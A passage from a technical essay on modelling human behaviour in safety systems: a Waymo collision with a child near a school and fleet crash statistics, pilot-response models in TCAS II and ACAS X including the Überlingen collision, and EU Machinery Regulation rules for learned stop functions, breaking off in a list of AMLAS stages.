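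NIEON is a model of human behavior, and it has the same weaknesses as the simulated pedestrians developers use in testing. It predicts what a person would have done in an event they never experienced. Its evidence comes from volunteers in other places, whose recordings probably include few children running out from between stopped cars.

### The speed before she appeared

The comparison also starts NIEON at the Waymo's speed of 17 mph and changes only the response, so it doesn't test whether an attentive driver would have been driving past that queue at 17 mph.

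The Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting her. In the braking formula, this reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking from the same point, a car travelling at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching her, so slowing down by 1.1 mph beforehand would have prevented the contact.

The same calculation works for other approach speeds. In the right-hand column, the driver starts braking 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo:

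| Approach speed | Impact speed with Waymo's response | Impact speed with the model driver's response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the posted limit) | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15.9 mph | Stops just in time | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 40 cm short | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | 6 mph |

A human driver with NIEON's reactions who passed the queue at 13 mph, about 4 mph slower than the Waymo, would have hit the girl about as hard as the Waymo did. In this encounter, a cautious parent could have made up for reacting more slowly than the computer by easing off the accelerator.

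The first row of the table is the best argument for Waymo. At the legal limit, a car with Waymo's reaction time would still have hit the girl at 19 mph, and an attentive human would barely have started braking before impact. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit while many people in school zones don't, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. If most drivers pass that school at 25 mph, replacing them with Waymos would make the street safer.

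All of these figures assume that the girl appears at the same distance in front of each car. A car that had driven more slowly from the corner would have been further back when she ran out, and might never have met her. She came from the Waymo's left and the right side of its front hit her, so she had almost crossed its path, and a car arriving slightly later might have missed her without stopping. A different delay could equally have put another child in front of the car. Over many such encounters, these chance differences in timing should roughly even out, leaving the slower car with the advantage of a shorter stopping distance.

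Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports Waymo's position that the car performed exactly as planned. If so, its speed of 17 mph was also planned, and NHTSA's question is about that speed. Waymo or the regulator could test this choice of speed fairly easily by measuring how fast people drive past the same school at 8:30 on a weekday, then rerunning the comparison with the speeds that careful drivers choose.

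### The record of the whole fleet

A single crash can't show whether Waymo's cars are dangerous to pedestrians. For that, the company points to its overall record. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

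| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Anyone reported injured | 1,023 | 182 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% (84% to 97%) |

The counts in the first two rows are approximate and were calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo's own crashes.

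This evidence is much stronger than the 14 mph claim. It needs no model of an attentive driver, because it comes from real collisions with pedestrians, and it tests the cars' choice of speed together with their reactions. Waymo argues that at this scale its cars regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, and that its crash rate would not be so low if they handled these encounters badly. The argument is limited but seems right. If Waymo's cars habitually drove too fast around hidden pedestrians, it would be hard to explain why they had 7 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93.

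Independent researchers found similar overall results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study that found 68% fewer crashes, used the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The researchers counted crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including borderline cases. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

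The human benchmark is the least certain part of both comparisons. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures because about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis operate. Teoh and colleagues do not correct for unreported crashes, and they average over the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but the fivefold gap shows how much the expected number of crashes depends on them.

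Even so, Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers under every plausible benchmark. Across all its cities, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including crashes with minor injuries that were never reported to police. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark for human drivers excludes such crashes and is 1.49. This comparison is biased against Waymo, yet its rate is still 55% lower.

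Teoh and colleagues also object that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a person could. They add that nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This affects the figures for all injuries much more than those for pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, because no federal rule requires companies to report it. Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing. IIHS president David Harkey describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

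Deaths are still too rare to compare, and Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles to report on them separately. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need for a comparison.

### What an average can show about children

Waymo's record with pedestrians in general is hard to apply to children near schools. In the independent data, Waymo's cars had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian. The ratio to human drivers is 0.24, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69, which is compatible with anything from 97% fewer such crashes to 69% more. Waymo's later count of 7 against 93 is conclusive for pedestrians as a whole, but the company does not say how many of either number involved children.

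Suppose that the girl in Santa Monica was the only child among the seven. If a tenth of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers involved children, that would be about nine crashes, and Waymo's one would be clear evidence that it does better. If a twentieth did, that would be fewer than five, and Waymo's one would be compatible with a rate slightly worse than that of human drivers. KQED reports that federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child, though not whether that child was a pedestrian.

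Driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times is a still smaller part of the record. If it accounts for one mile in a thousand, Waymo has driven about 271,000 such miles. One injury in that distance is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 57,000 miles. Human drivers, averaged over all streets and hours, injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. Waymo has driven too few miles near schools at these times to judge its safety there by counting injuries. The comparison doesn't suggest that it is worse than human drivers, because their rate under the same conditions is also unknown.

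A low crash rate can coexist with a specific fault, such as illegally passing stopped school buses, because it doesn't count violations in which the car hits nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In Austin, where Waymo's injury crash rate is 84% below the human benchmark, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped buses. Claims Journal reports that in one case the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta, where Waymo's rate is 87% below the benchmark, recorded six more violations.

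### New software and new cities

Waymo pools its 271.3 million miles across many software versions because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It notes that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that researchers also pool data this way when they study automatic braking. Pooling is sensible for measuring the technology's overall effect, but a passenger or a regulator also wants to know about the version on the road today.

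If a new release doubled the rate at which Waymo's cars injure pedestrians, the average number of such crashes per 10 million miles would rise from 0.26 to 0.52. The worse release would still have about a 60% chance of driving 10 million miles without one. Waymo would probably replace it before anyone could see the difference in the injury figures.

Riggs told KQED that Waymo can send a correction to every car, so the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". This is an advantage over human drivers, who each have to learn separately, but only if the correction works. Waymo said it had finished updating how its cars handle school buses by mid-November 2025, and it announced a formal recall in December. NHTSA now says most of the school bus violations happened after that update. In November 2026 it began an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate, according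 to Claims Journal.

New cities cause a similar problem. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in places Waymo has yet to enter. Their figure for Austin, where Waymo had only just begun, was 3% above the human rate, but that figure was based on two crashes. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there, and its injury record looks about as good as it does elsewhere. The early figure was probably due to chance, and a very low figure based on so few crashes would have been equally weak evidence. None of the cities in the record gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about drivers and pedestrians on icy streets.

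Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough in its safety case, which it completes before releasing a version of the software. It treats the crash record as a later check, not as proof. The assumption about hidden children therefore belongs in the safety case, along with the speeds that result from it outside schools. A certifier could check those speeds against the cars' logs for every school run, without waiting for another collision with a child.

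## Pilot models in aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, so the system prevents a collision only if they follow its instructions in time. The figures for how pilots are assumed to respond are public, and every maker of collision avoidance equipment uses the same ones, whereas makers of driverless cars choose their own figures for how fast a hidden child might run.

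### The pilot in the calculation

TCAS II estimates how soon two aircraft will meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. According to a booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, pilots at cruising altitude hear a warning about nearby traffic roughly 48 seconds before the closest point and an instruction, called a *resolution advisory*, roughly 35 seconds before it. To choose the instruction, the computer projects the other aircraft's path and simulates its own aircraft climbing and descending. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point, unless that would cross the other aircraft's altitude and the opposite direction leaves enough room. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first to choose a direction transmits it and the other takes the opposite one.

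Simulating the aircraft also requires simulating its pilot. The FAA assumes that the pilot starts to manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the system's advice, accelerating at 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If the system later strengthens or reverses its advice, the pilot should respond within 2.5 seconds, at 0.35 g. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) cites the same 5 seconds and 0.25 g from the manual of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

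Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 35 seconds from colliding, and only one of them manoeuvres. Its pilot takes 5 seconds to react and another 3.1 to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The aircraft moves 39 feet vertically while it accelerates and 672 feet in the remaining 26.9 seconds, for a vertical separation of about 711 feet. TCAS II aims for 600 feet at that altitude. Each extra second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet, so a pilot who starts after 10 seconds falls just short of the target, and one who starts after 20 seconds gets 336 feet.

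### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Near collisions are too rare to test the system on real ones alone, so engineers generate artificial encounters. An *encounter model* describes statistically how aircraft fly when they come close to each other. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer used an existing model built from nine months of radar recordings. One part samples the starting positions and speeds, and another samples how each aircraft's turn rate, climb rate and airspeed change from moment to moment. The model also describes human behavior, because those changes reflect decisions by pilots and controllers.

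An encounter model can go out of date when the rules change. Aviation authorities halved the vertical spacing between aircraft at high altitude to 1,000 feet, so TCAS II's designers had to lower its alert thresholds.

Engineers run the same encounters with and without the system and compare the results:

risk ratio = chance of a near collision with the system ÷ chance without it

The risk ratio is the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it. A near collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The number with the system includes near collisions it failed to prevent and any it caused. If 1,000 encounters would have ended in near collisions without the system, and it fails to prevent 40 of them and causes 9 new ones, the risk ratio is 49/1,000, or 4.9%.

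The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, gives that figure for the current version of TCAS II. According to the guide, the figure comes from models, not real traffic. It excludes surveillance errors and applies when pilots follow their advisories.

To see how much depends on the pilots, suppose that only one aircraft has the system and that a pilot who ignores an advisory gets no protection. If a share c of pilots comply, the risk ratio is 0.049c + (1 − c):

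| Pilots who comply | Risk ratio | Risk ratio if the system's advice were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 5% |
| 90% | 14.4% | 10% |
| 75% | 28.7% | 25% |
| 55% | 47.7% | 45% |

Collision risk almost doubles when the share of pilots who don't follow the collision avoidance system's advice rises from zero to 5%. When 10% ignore it, perfecting the advice would remove less than a third of the remaining risk. EUROCONTROL calls pilots' responses the most important single factor in how well TCAS II performs.

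### How often pilots follow the advice

An aircraft that receives an advisory transmits a record of it to radar stations on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski used a year of these records from Europe's busiest airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They studied 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and measured compliance in two ways.

Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after 8 seconds, and only 37.9% had. This test is too strict, because a pilot who is told to descend while climbing at 1,500 feet a minute would still be climbing slightly after 8 seconds, even if they responded exactly as TCAS II assumes.

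Method B compares the aircraft with the assumed pilot. It allows 5 seconds to react, then 0.25 g, with a tolerance of 300 feet a minute for radar error. By this measure, 55.0% followed the advisory. That figure rests on 894 advisories and appears to omit instructions to level off that lasted less than 16 seconds. The study's more detailed counts include them, and give almost the same total:

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
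|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0.1% | 5% |
| All | 1,029 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

So the standard pilot model describes only a little over half of real responses. The true risk ratio is probably well below the 47.7% in the earlier table, because most of the other pilots at least moved in the right direction. Many of these encounters were harmless. Controllers often clear a climbing aircraft to level off 1,000 feet below another, and if it climbs fast, TCAS II reacts before the pilot levels off as planned. A pilot who knows this may respond less urgently than on a real collision course. The risk ratio depends on compliance in encounters that would otherwise have ended in near collisions, and even nine million hours contain very few of those encounters.

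An average also hides the situations in which the model fails worst. Of 38 crews in level flight who were told to climb or descend, 2 followed the advisory and 24 did not respond. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, criticise standard pilot models for ignoring such differences between encounters, and warn that simulations using these models can understate the risk of collision. If pilots respond least in the most dangerous encounter geometries, a model with the right average will still understate that risk.

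Radar can't show why pilots didn't comply. The FAA attributes most cases of no response to pilots seeing the other aircraft or flying parallel approaches to an airport. That can't be the whole explanation, because pilots also followed few climb advisories above 29,000 feet, where aircraft close on each other faster and are harder to spot in time. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation also mentions pilots' reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and their fear of later scrutiny.

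EUROCONTROL analysed 90 cases in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow. In two of the seven most severe cases, a crew had failed to follow an advisory.

### Überlingen

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the system chooses each aircraft's advisory assuming that the other crew will also comply, so one compliant crew may not be enough to prevent a collision. If a tenth of crews ignore advisories independently of one another, both crews will do so in only one encounter in a hundred, but the assumption also fails when just one crew ignores its advisory.

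On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

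The Boeing's crew did what the pilot model predicted, but the Tupolev's crew did not, and the Boeing flew into the Tupolev's path. Most controllers learn of an advisory only if a pilot reports it, so the controller did not know that his instruction contradicted one. The Tupolev's pilots received opposite instructions from the controller and the collision avoidance system, and the rules at the time did not make clear enough which to follow.

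According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, the rules now require pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to report immediately any advisory that takes them away from their clearance. Once a controller has received such a report, FAA rules forbid them from giving that aircraft an instruction that contradicts the advisory. The FAA also urges airlines to have pilots practise responding to several kinds of advisory in flight simulators, in both initial and repeat training. Four months after the collision, EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002) listed pilot and controller training, as well as monitoring and reporting, among the areas that needed improvement.

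Engineers also changed the logic. The version then in use could reverse its advice when one crew manoeuvred against it, but might not do so if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as they may when both descend together. A near collision in Japan in 2001 had exposed the same weakness. Version 7.1 detects this situation and can reverse its advice to the compliant crew. Its standard was ready in June 2008, six years after Überlingen.

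### Changing the advice to suit the pilots

The same version also corrected a mistake unrelated to Überlingen. An older advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that monitoring found many cases in which pilots sped up instead. Designers replaced the old wording with "Level off, level off", which often requires a bigger change than necessary but is much harder to misunderstand. In Michalski and Drozdowski's data, only one of the 759 responses to the new advisory went the wrong way by Method B. They had no comparable count for the old wording, but one in 759 is a low error rate.

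An earlier revision also changed an instruction to suit how pilots behaved. Pilots had ignored most first advisories that told them to reverse direction, for example to climb while descending. For some encounters between well-separated aircraft, designers therefore made the first instruction a limit on vertical speed, and the system now tells pilots to reverse only if that doesn't work. In both cases, designers kept the standard pilot model in the calculation and changed the instruction until real pilots behaved more like the model. Fixing a bad instruction is often better than modeling more accurately how people misunderstand it.

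### Building the uncertainty into the advice

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, replaces most of the handwritten rules with advice that a computer works out in advance. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested the idea in a research prototype in 2011. They gave the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding in each second, instead of assuming a fixed 5-second delay. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but it exceeds 10 seconds about 13% of the time.

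They then assigned a cost to each outcome: 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for issuing an advisory, 0.01 for reversing it and 0.009 for strengthening it. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time:

cost of an action now = its immediate cost + average, over what may happen in the next second, of the lowest cost from there

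In flight, the system looks up the expected cost of each action and chooses the action with the lowest. In one simulated encounter, the expected costs were 0.044 for "descend", 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for "climb", so the system issued a descend advisory, six seconds before TCAS II would have. It also keeps estimating whether the pilot is complying, by comparing each new vertical speed with what a responsive and an unresponsive pilot would produce, and takes this estimate into account when choosing the next advisory.

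Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer ran half a million simulated encounters with an aircraft that had no collision avoidance system. The table gives near collisions per million encounters:

| Logic | Pilot always punctual | Delay varies; pilot may drop old advice when it changes | Delay varies; pilot may keep following old advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | 113 | 269 | 206 |
| New logic, designed for a punctual pilot | 58 | 140 | 93 |
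| New logic, designed for a varying delay | 59 | 72 | 65 |

Designing for unpredictable pilots has almost no downside when pilots respond on time, and it roughly halves the near collisions in the middle column. The middle column favors the logic in the last row, because the simulated pilots there follow the same model that the logic was designed for. The right-hand column uses a different model, and the advantage there is smaller but remains. Every simulated pilot still took an average of about 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory, so the test provides little evidence about pilots who never respond. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) had already raised the wider concern that a model used to compute the advice may not represent the real world.

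Europe's validation of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, included simulated pilots who ignored their advisories. EUROCONTROL reports that the new system's safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than TCAS II's when pilots complied, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories, 638 compared with TCAS II's 1,624 in 12 million simulated flight hours. Pilots may trust advisories more if fewer of them are unnecessary, but the simulations couldn't test this.

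ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II in some respects. It was less effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped. In encounters with unequipped aircraft, it failed to give a traffic warning at least 5 seconds before the advisory in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS II. Pilots in those cases had less time to prepare, and it is not clear that the pilot model gives them a longer reaction time to account for this.

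### What aviation has that a street lacks

Airlines choose and train the pilots whose behavior the model predicts, and can retrain them when the records show a problem. Pilots hear one of a small set of standard phrases, each with a correct response, so an assessor can define compliance to within a few hundred feet a minute, which nobody can do for a pedestrian who has received no instruction. Transponders and radar automatically record the advisory and the response, which makes it possible to monitor changes in how pilots respond across a whole continent. Crews must also report advisories that change their clearance, although EUROCONTROL says that Europe still lacks comprehensive statistics from these reports.

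Pilots also have few chances to learn to exploit the system. In the busiest European airspace, an aircraft receives an advisory about once every 7,250 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years. A pedestrian in a city full of robotaxis may cross in front of several in a day. But this rarity also gives pilots almost no practice outside the simulator. The FAA also insists that air traffic procedures be safe without relying on TCAS II, which discourages controllers from using the system as a reason to leave smaller margins.

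Some Airbus aircraft can fly an advisory on autopilot while the crew monitors, so the safety argument need not depend on predicting the pilot's reaction. Engineers can measure the autopilot's delay and the strength of its manoeuvre. A car maker can similarly automate its car's braking, but it still has to predict the pedestrian's next step.

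## The European Machinery Regulation and learned safety functions

From 20 January 2027, a company that sells a robot with a learned stop function in the European Union will have to show that the function is safe, in many cases to an outside assessor. European machinery law gives no figure for how often workers may depart from a forecast of their behavior, whereas aviation regulators publish the pilot response that designers of collision avoidance systems should assume.

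The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. A correction moved its start date from 14 to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions, which advises manufacturers on product safety law. The Regulation covers factory and warehouse robots but excludes cars, aircraft and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

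A manufacturer must assess the risks, design the machine to meet essential health and safety requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. For most machines, including ordinary industrial robots, the manufacturer does all of this itself. Annex I lists the exceptions. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether the manufacturer sells them separately or builds them into a machine. These components need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

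The manufacturer can choose how the notified body assesses conformity. The body can examine the design and a specimen (*EU type-examination*), approve and audit the manufacturer's quality system, or examine every unit individually.

### Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving

Engineers usually train a predictor, fix its parameters and install an identical copy in each machine. Such a *frozen* network does not learn from the workers it observes. The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation has no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". It is therefore unclear whether a frozen network belongs in Part A.

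On a narrow reading, "self-evolving" means that the behaviour changes after sale. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" from the special rules on outside assessment, and a frozen network can neither learn nor evolve once it is installed. The binding text also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, a requirement that makes little sense for a network that never changes.

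Intertek, which sells certification and would gain from a broad reading, interprets the phrase to include pre-trained and frozen networks. It treats training as a form of evolution whose effects appear in operation. The preamble gives this reading some support. It cites "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network can be as opaque and dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. It also describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", whereas nobody programmed a predictor's forecasts line by line.

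The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad reading better serves its purpose, since all the missed movements in the 2026 experiment by Thumm and colleagues came from a network that had stopped learning. *MEG meeting minutes (2025)*, from the EU's expert group on machinery, record preparations for an official guide to the Regulation. The guide could settle which reading is used in practice, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

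How much depends on the answer varies with how the company sells the predictor. Part B of Annex I lists devices that detect people and logic units that carry out safety functions. A manufacturer can assess these itself only if it follows *harmonised standards* that cover every relevant requirement. These are European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, and a manufacturer that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. No harmonised standard yet covers learned forecasts of human movement. Part B has no matching entry for systems built into a machine, which appears to leave this result:

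| | Predictor sold separately | Predictor built into a robot by the robot's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as self-evolving | Notified body | Notified body, for the predictor only |
| Does not count as self-evolving | Notified body, until suitable harmonised standards exist | Manufacturer alone |

A robot maker with a frozen predictor would still be wise to use a notified body. Outside assessment takes time and money, but a company that wrongly assessed its own product might have to withdraw it from sale.

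Predictors that adjust themselves while running count as self-evolving on either reading. Adaptive conformal prediction, for example, shrinks the region around a worker after every successful forecast. This method is also subject to a separate rule that forbids a machine from changing its own safety settings if the change could create a hazard. It would be hard to defend the method under that rule if the region kept shrinking until it no longer contained the worker.

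### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was originally going to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly, including the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and a new rule on testing in real conditions. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, reports that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

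The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The data rules could help an assessor evaluate a predictor of human behaviour, because the AI Act requires data that suit the geographical and behavioural setting in which a system will work. For example, recordings of actors in a laboratory would be weak evidence that a predictor works on a packing line.

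Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. But unless the Commission acts early, companies will be able to sell learned stop functions for about 18 months before the new requirements apply.

The AI Act's requirements due in 2028 may not apply to every predictor, because the Act classifies a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. A frozen predictor built into a robot appears to fall outside them if it doesn't need that assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" may therefore determine both who checks the predictor and which rules it has to meet.

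### The file for one camera unit

Suppose a company sells a camera unit that forecasts where workers will be over the next 0.4 seconds and slows a robot arm if it could reach them. The company applies for EU type-examination and sends its technical file to a notified body. Existing standards cover the parts of the file unevenly:

| Part of the file | What existing standards offer | What remains open |
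|---|---|---|
| Intended use and misuse | A procedure for assessing risk, in ISO 12100 | How often people will depart from the intended use |
| Detecting a person | Tests with standard objects, in the IEC 61496 series | Whether a forecast of the person's next movement is right |
| Separation distance | Formulas in ISO 13855 and ISO 10218 | What evidence justifies replacing the fixed human speed |
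| Performance level and architecture | Calculations and design rules in ISO 13849-1 | How to count wrong forecasts by working equipment |
| Training and test data | No test specific to machinery | How many workers to record, and which ones |
| Updates | General rules for changing safety software | How much to retest after retraining |

The company describes the intended use as one arm at an indoor bench, with no more than two trained adults in view. The company's claim does not cover a factory that puts a third person at the bench.

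The file also has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Union defines as unintended use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Grabbing at a falling part surely qualifies. So does waving a hand at the camera to see whether the arm slows, since people in Soni and Fox's experiment deliberately tested a vehicle's safety operator. The preamble has the narrower phrase "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a manufacturer might cite "lawful" to exclude a worker who climbs over a barrier. But the binding definition omits that word and a preamble can't override it, so the assessor should expect the file to cover that worker.

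For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must, "where appropriate", describe the data and the testing. The Regulation sets no minimum number of people to record, but it requires designers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. That gives an assessor a reason to ask who was recorded.

Suppose the risk assessment calls for performance level d. The company can calculate how often its cameras, computer and relays will fail, but the usual formulas don't cover wrong forecasts from equipment that is working properly. If the assessor adds wrong forecasts to the total, the 2026 experiment's bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour leaves only 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the hardware out of the 10⁻⁶ that level d allows. The hardware alone would then have to meet level e for the function to reach level d. If the assessor leaves wrong forecasts out, the certified level excludes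 what may be the most likely cause of injury.

The Regulation is even stricter about architecture. It requires that errors in the control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and no one can guarantee that a learned predictor will meet this requirement literally. A general clause helps the company by requiring a machine only to come as close as possible to an objective when the state of the art does not allow it to meet that objective in full. An assessor could reply that the state of the art already includes a laser scanner that uses a fixed value for human speed, and that engineers can check its logic completely.

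### Updates, renewals and the workplace

A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change that may affect conformity and get additional approval for it. A manufacturer that retrained its predictor every month could need about 60 approvals over those five years. Approval of its quality system might suit it better, because the notified body would then assess the procedures for designing and testing each version, and the manufacturer would have to report changes to those procedures.

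Changes in workers' behaviour don't trigger a review. The manufacturer has to request one when the design changes, when the state of the art changes or before the certificate expires. If neither the design nor the state of the art has changed, the notified body renews the certificate without new tests. Workers who have learned that the arm always slows may now reach in earlier, yet the predictor's certificate could be renewed for another five years based on recordings made before any of them had worked with it. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product no longer conforms must correct it, but has to sample products in use only when it considers this appropriate to the risk. The monitoring rules due in 2028 should narrow this gap for predictors that count as high-risk.

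Self-evolving systems must also be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. At 25 forecasts a second, one camera would make about 160 million forecasts in a year of one shift per working day. Comparing these forecasts with where the workers went would provide excellent evidence of how well the human model predicts. But the Regulation provides for this record only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. A company that wants to use it for routine monitoring would have to establish separately that it may do so, including under data protection law.

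The certificate covers only the camera unit. The integrator who installs the unit decides how close the bench is and how often people enter the arm's path. According to the European Union, a machine doesn't need outside assessment merely because it contains a component that has already passed one. The notified body therefore examines the predictor without seeing the workplace, and the integrator can usually approve the finished cell alone.

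### Guidance that could fill the gap

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and must consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Several documents on AI safety are therefore relevant, even though none gives a presumption of conformity with the Regulation. They differ in how they would handle a claim about workers, such as the claim that the camera unit's forecast regions miss a worker no more than once in 10,000 forecasts.

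ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, connects AI with functional safety, the branch of engineering behind performance levels. It classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, and a predictor that controls when the arm stops is in the most direct category. It also classifies the technology by whether engineers can assure it with existing standards, can do so with additional methods, or have no adequate methods yet. The report lists changes in the operating environment among the risk factors, so an assessor could use it to ask whether workers still behave as they did in the recordings. But it contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

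The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, still in draft in 2025, is meant to turn this approach into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples. A technical specification would give assessors in different countries a common set of questions, but it would not by itself establish how many workers are enough. Following it would give a presumption of conformity only if it became a harmonised European standard.

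UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment but lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. Its most useful idea for a human model is the *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in operation. The camera unit's miss rate and the speed of workers' hands could both be indicators.

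Suppose the safety case assumes that workers exceed 2 m/s beside the arm no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the cameras record three such movements in the first 500 hours. If the assumption were right, the chance of seeing three or more would be at most 1.4%. Provided that the cameras measure fast movements reliably, the developer would have good reason to revise the safety case without waiting for an accident.

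AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a free method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. For the camera unit, its six stages would look like this:

1. The developer defines what the predictor does and where it will work.
2. The developer turns "the arm must stop before it touches anyone" into requirements for the network, such as a miss rate and a range of postures and clothing.
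3. The developer shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. The developer justifies the choice of network and how it was trained.
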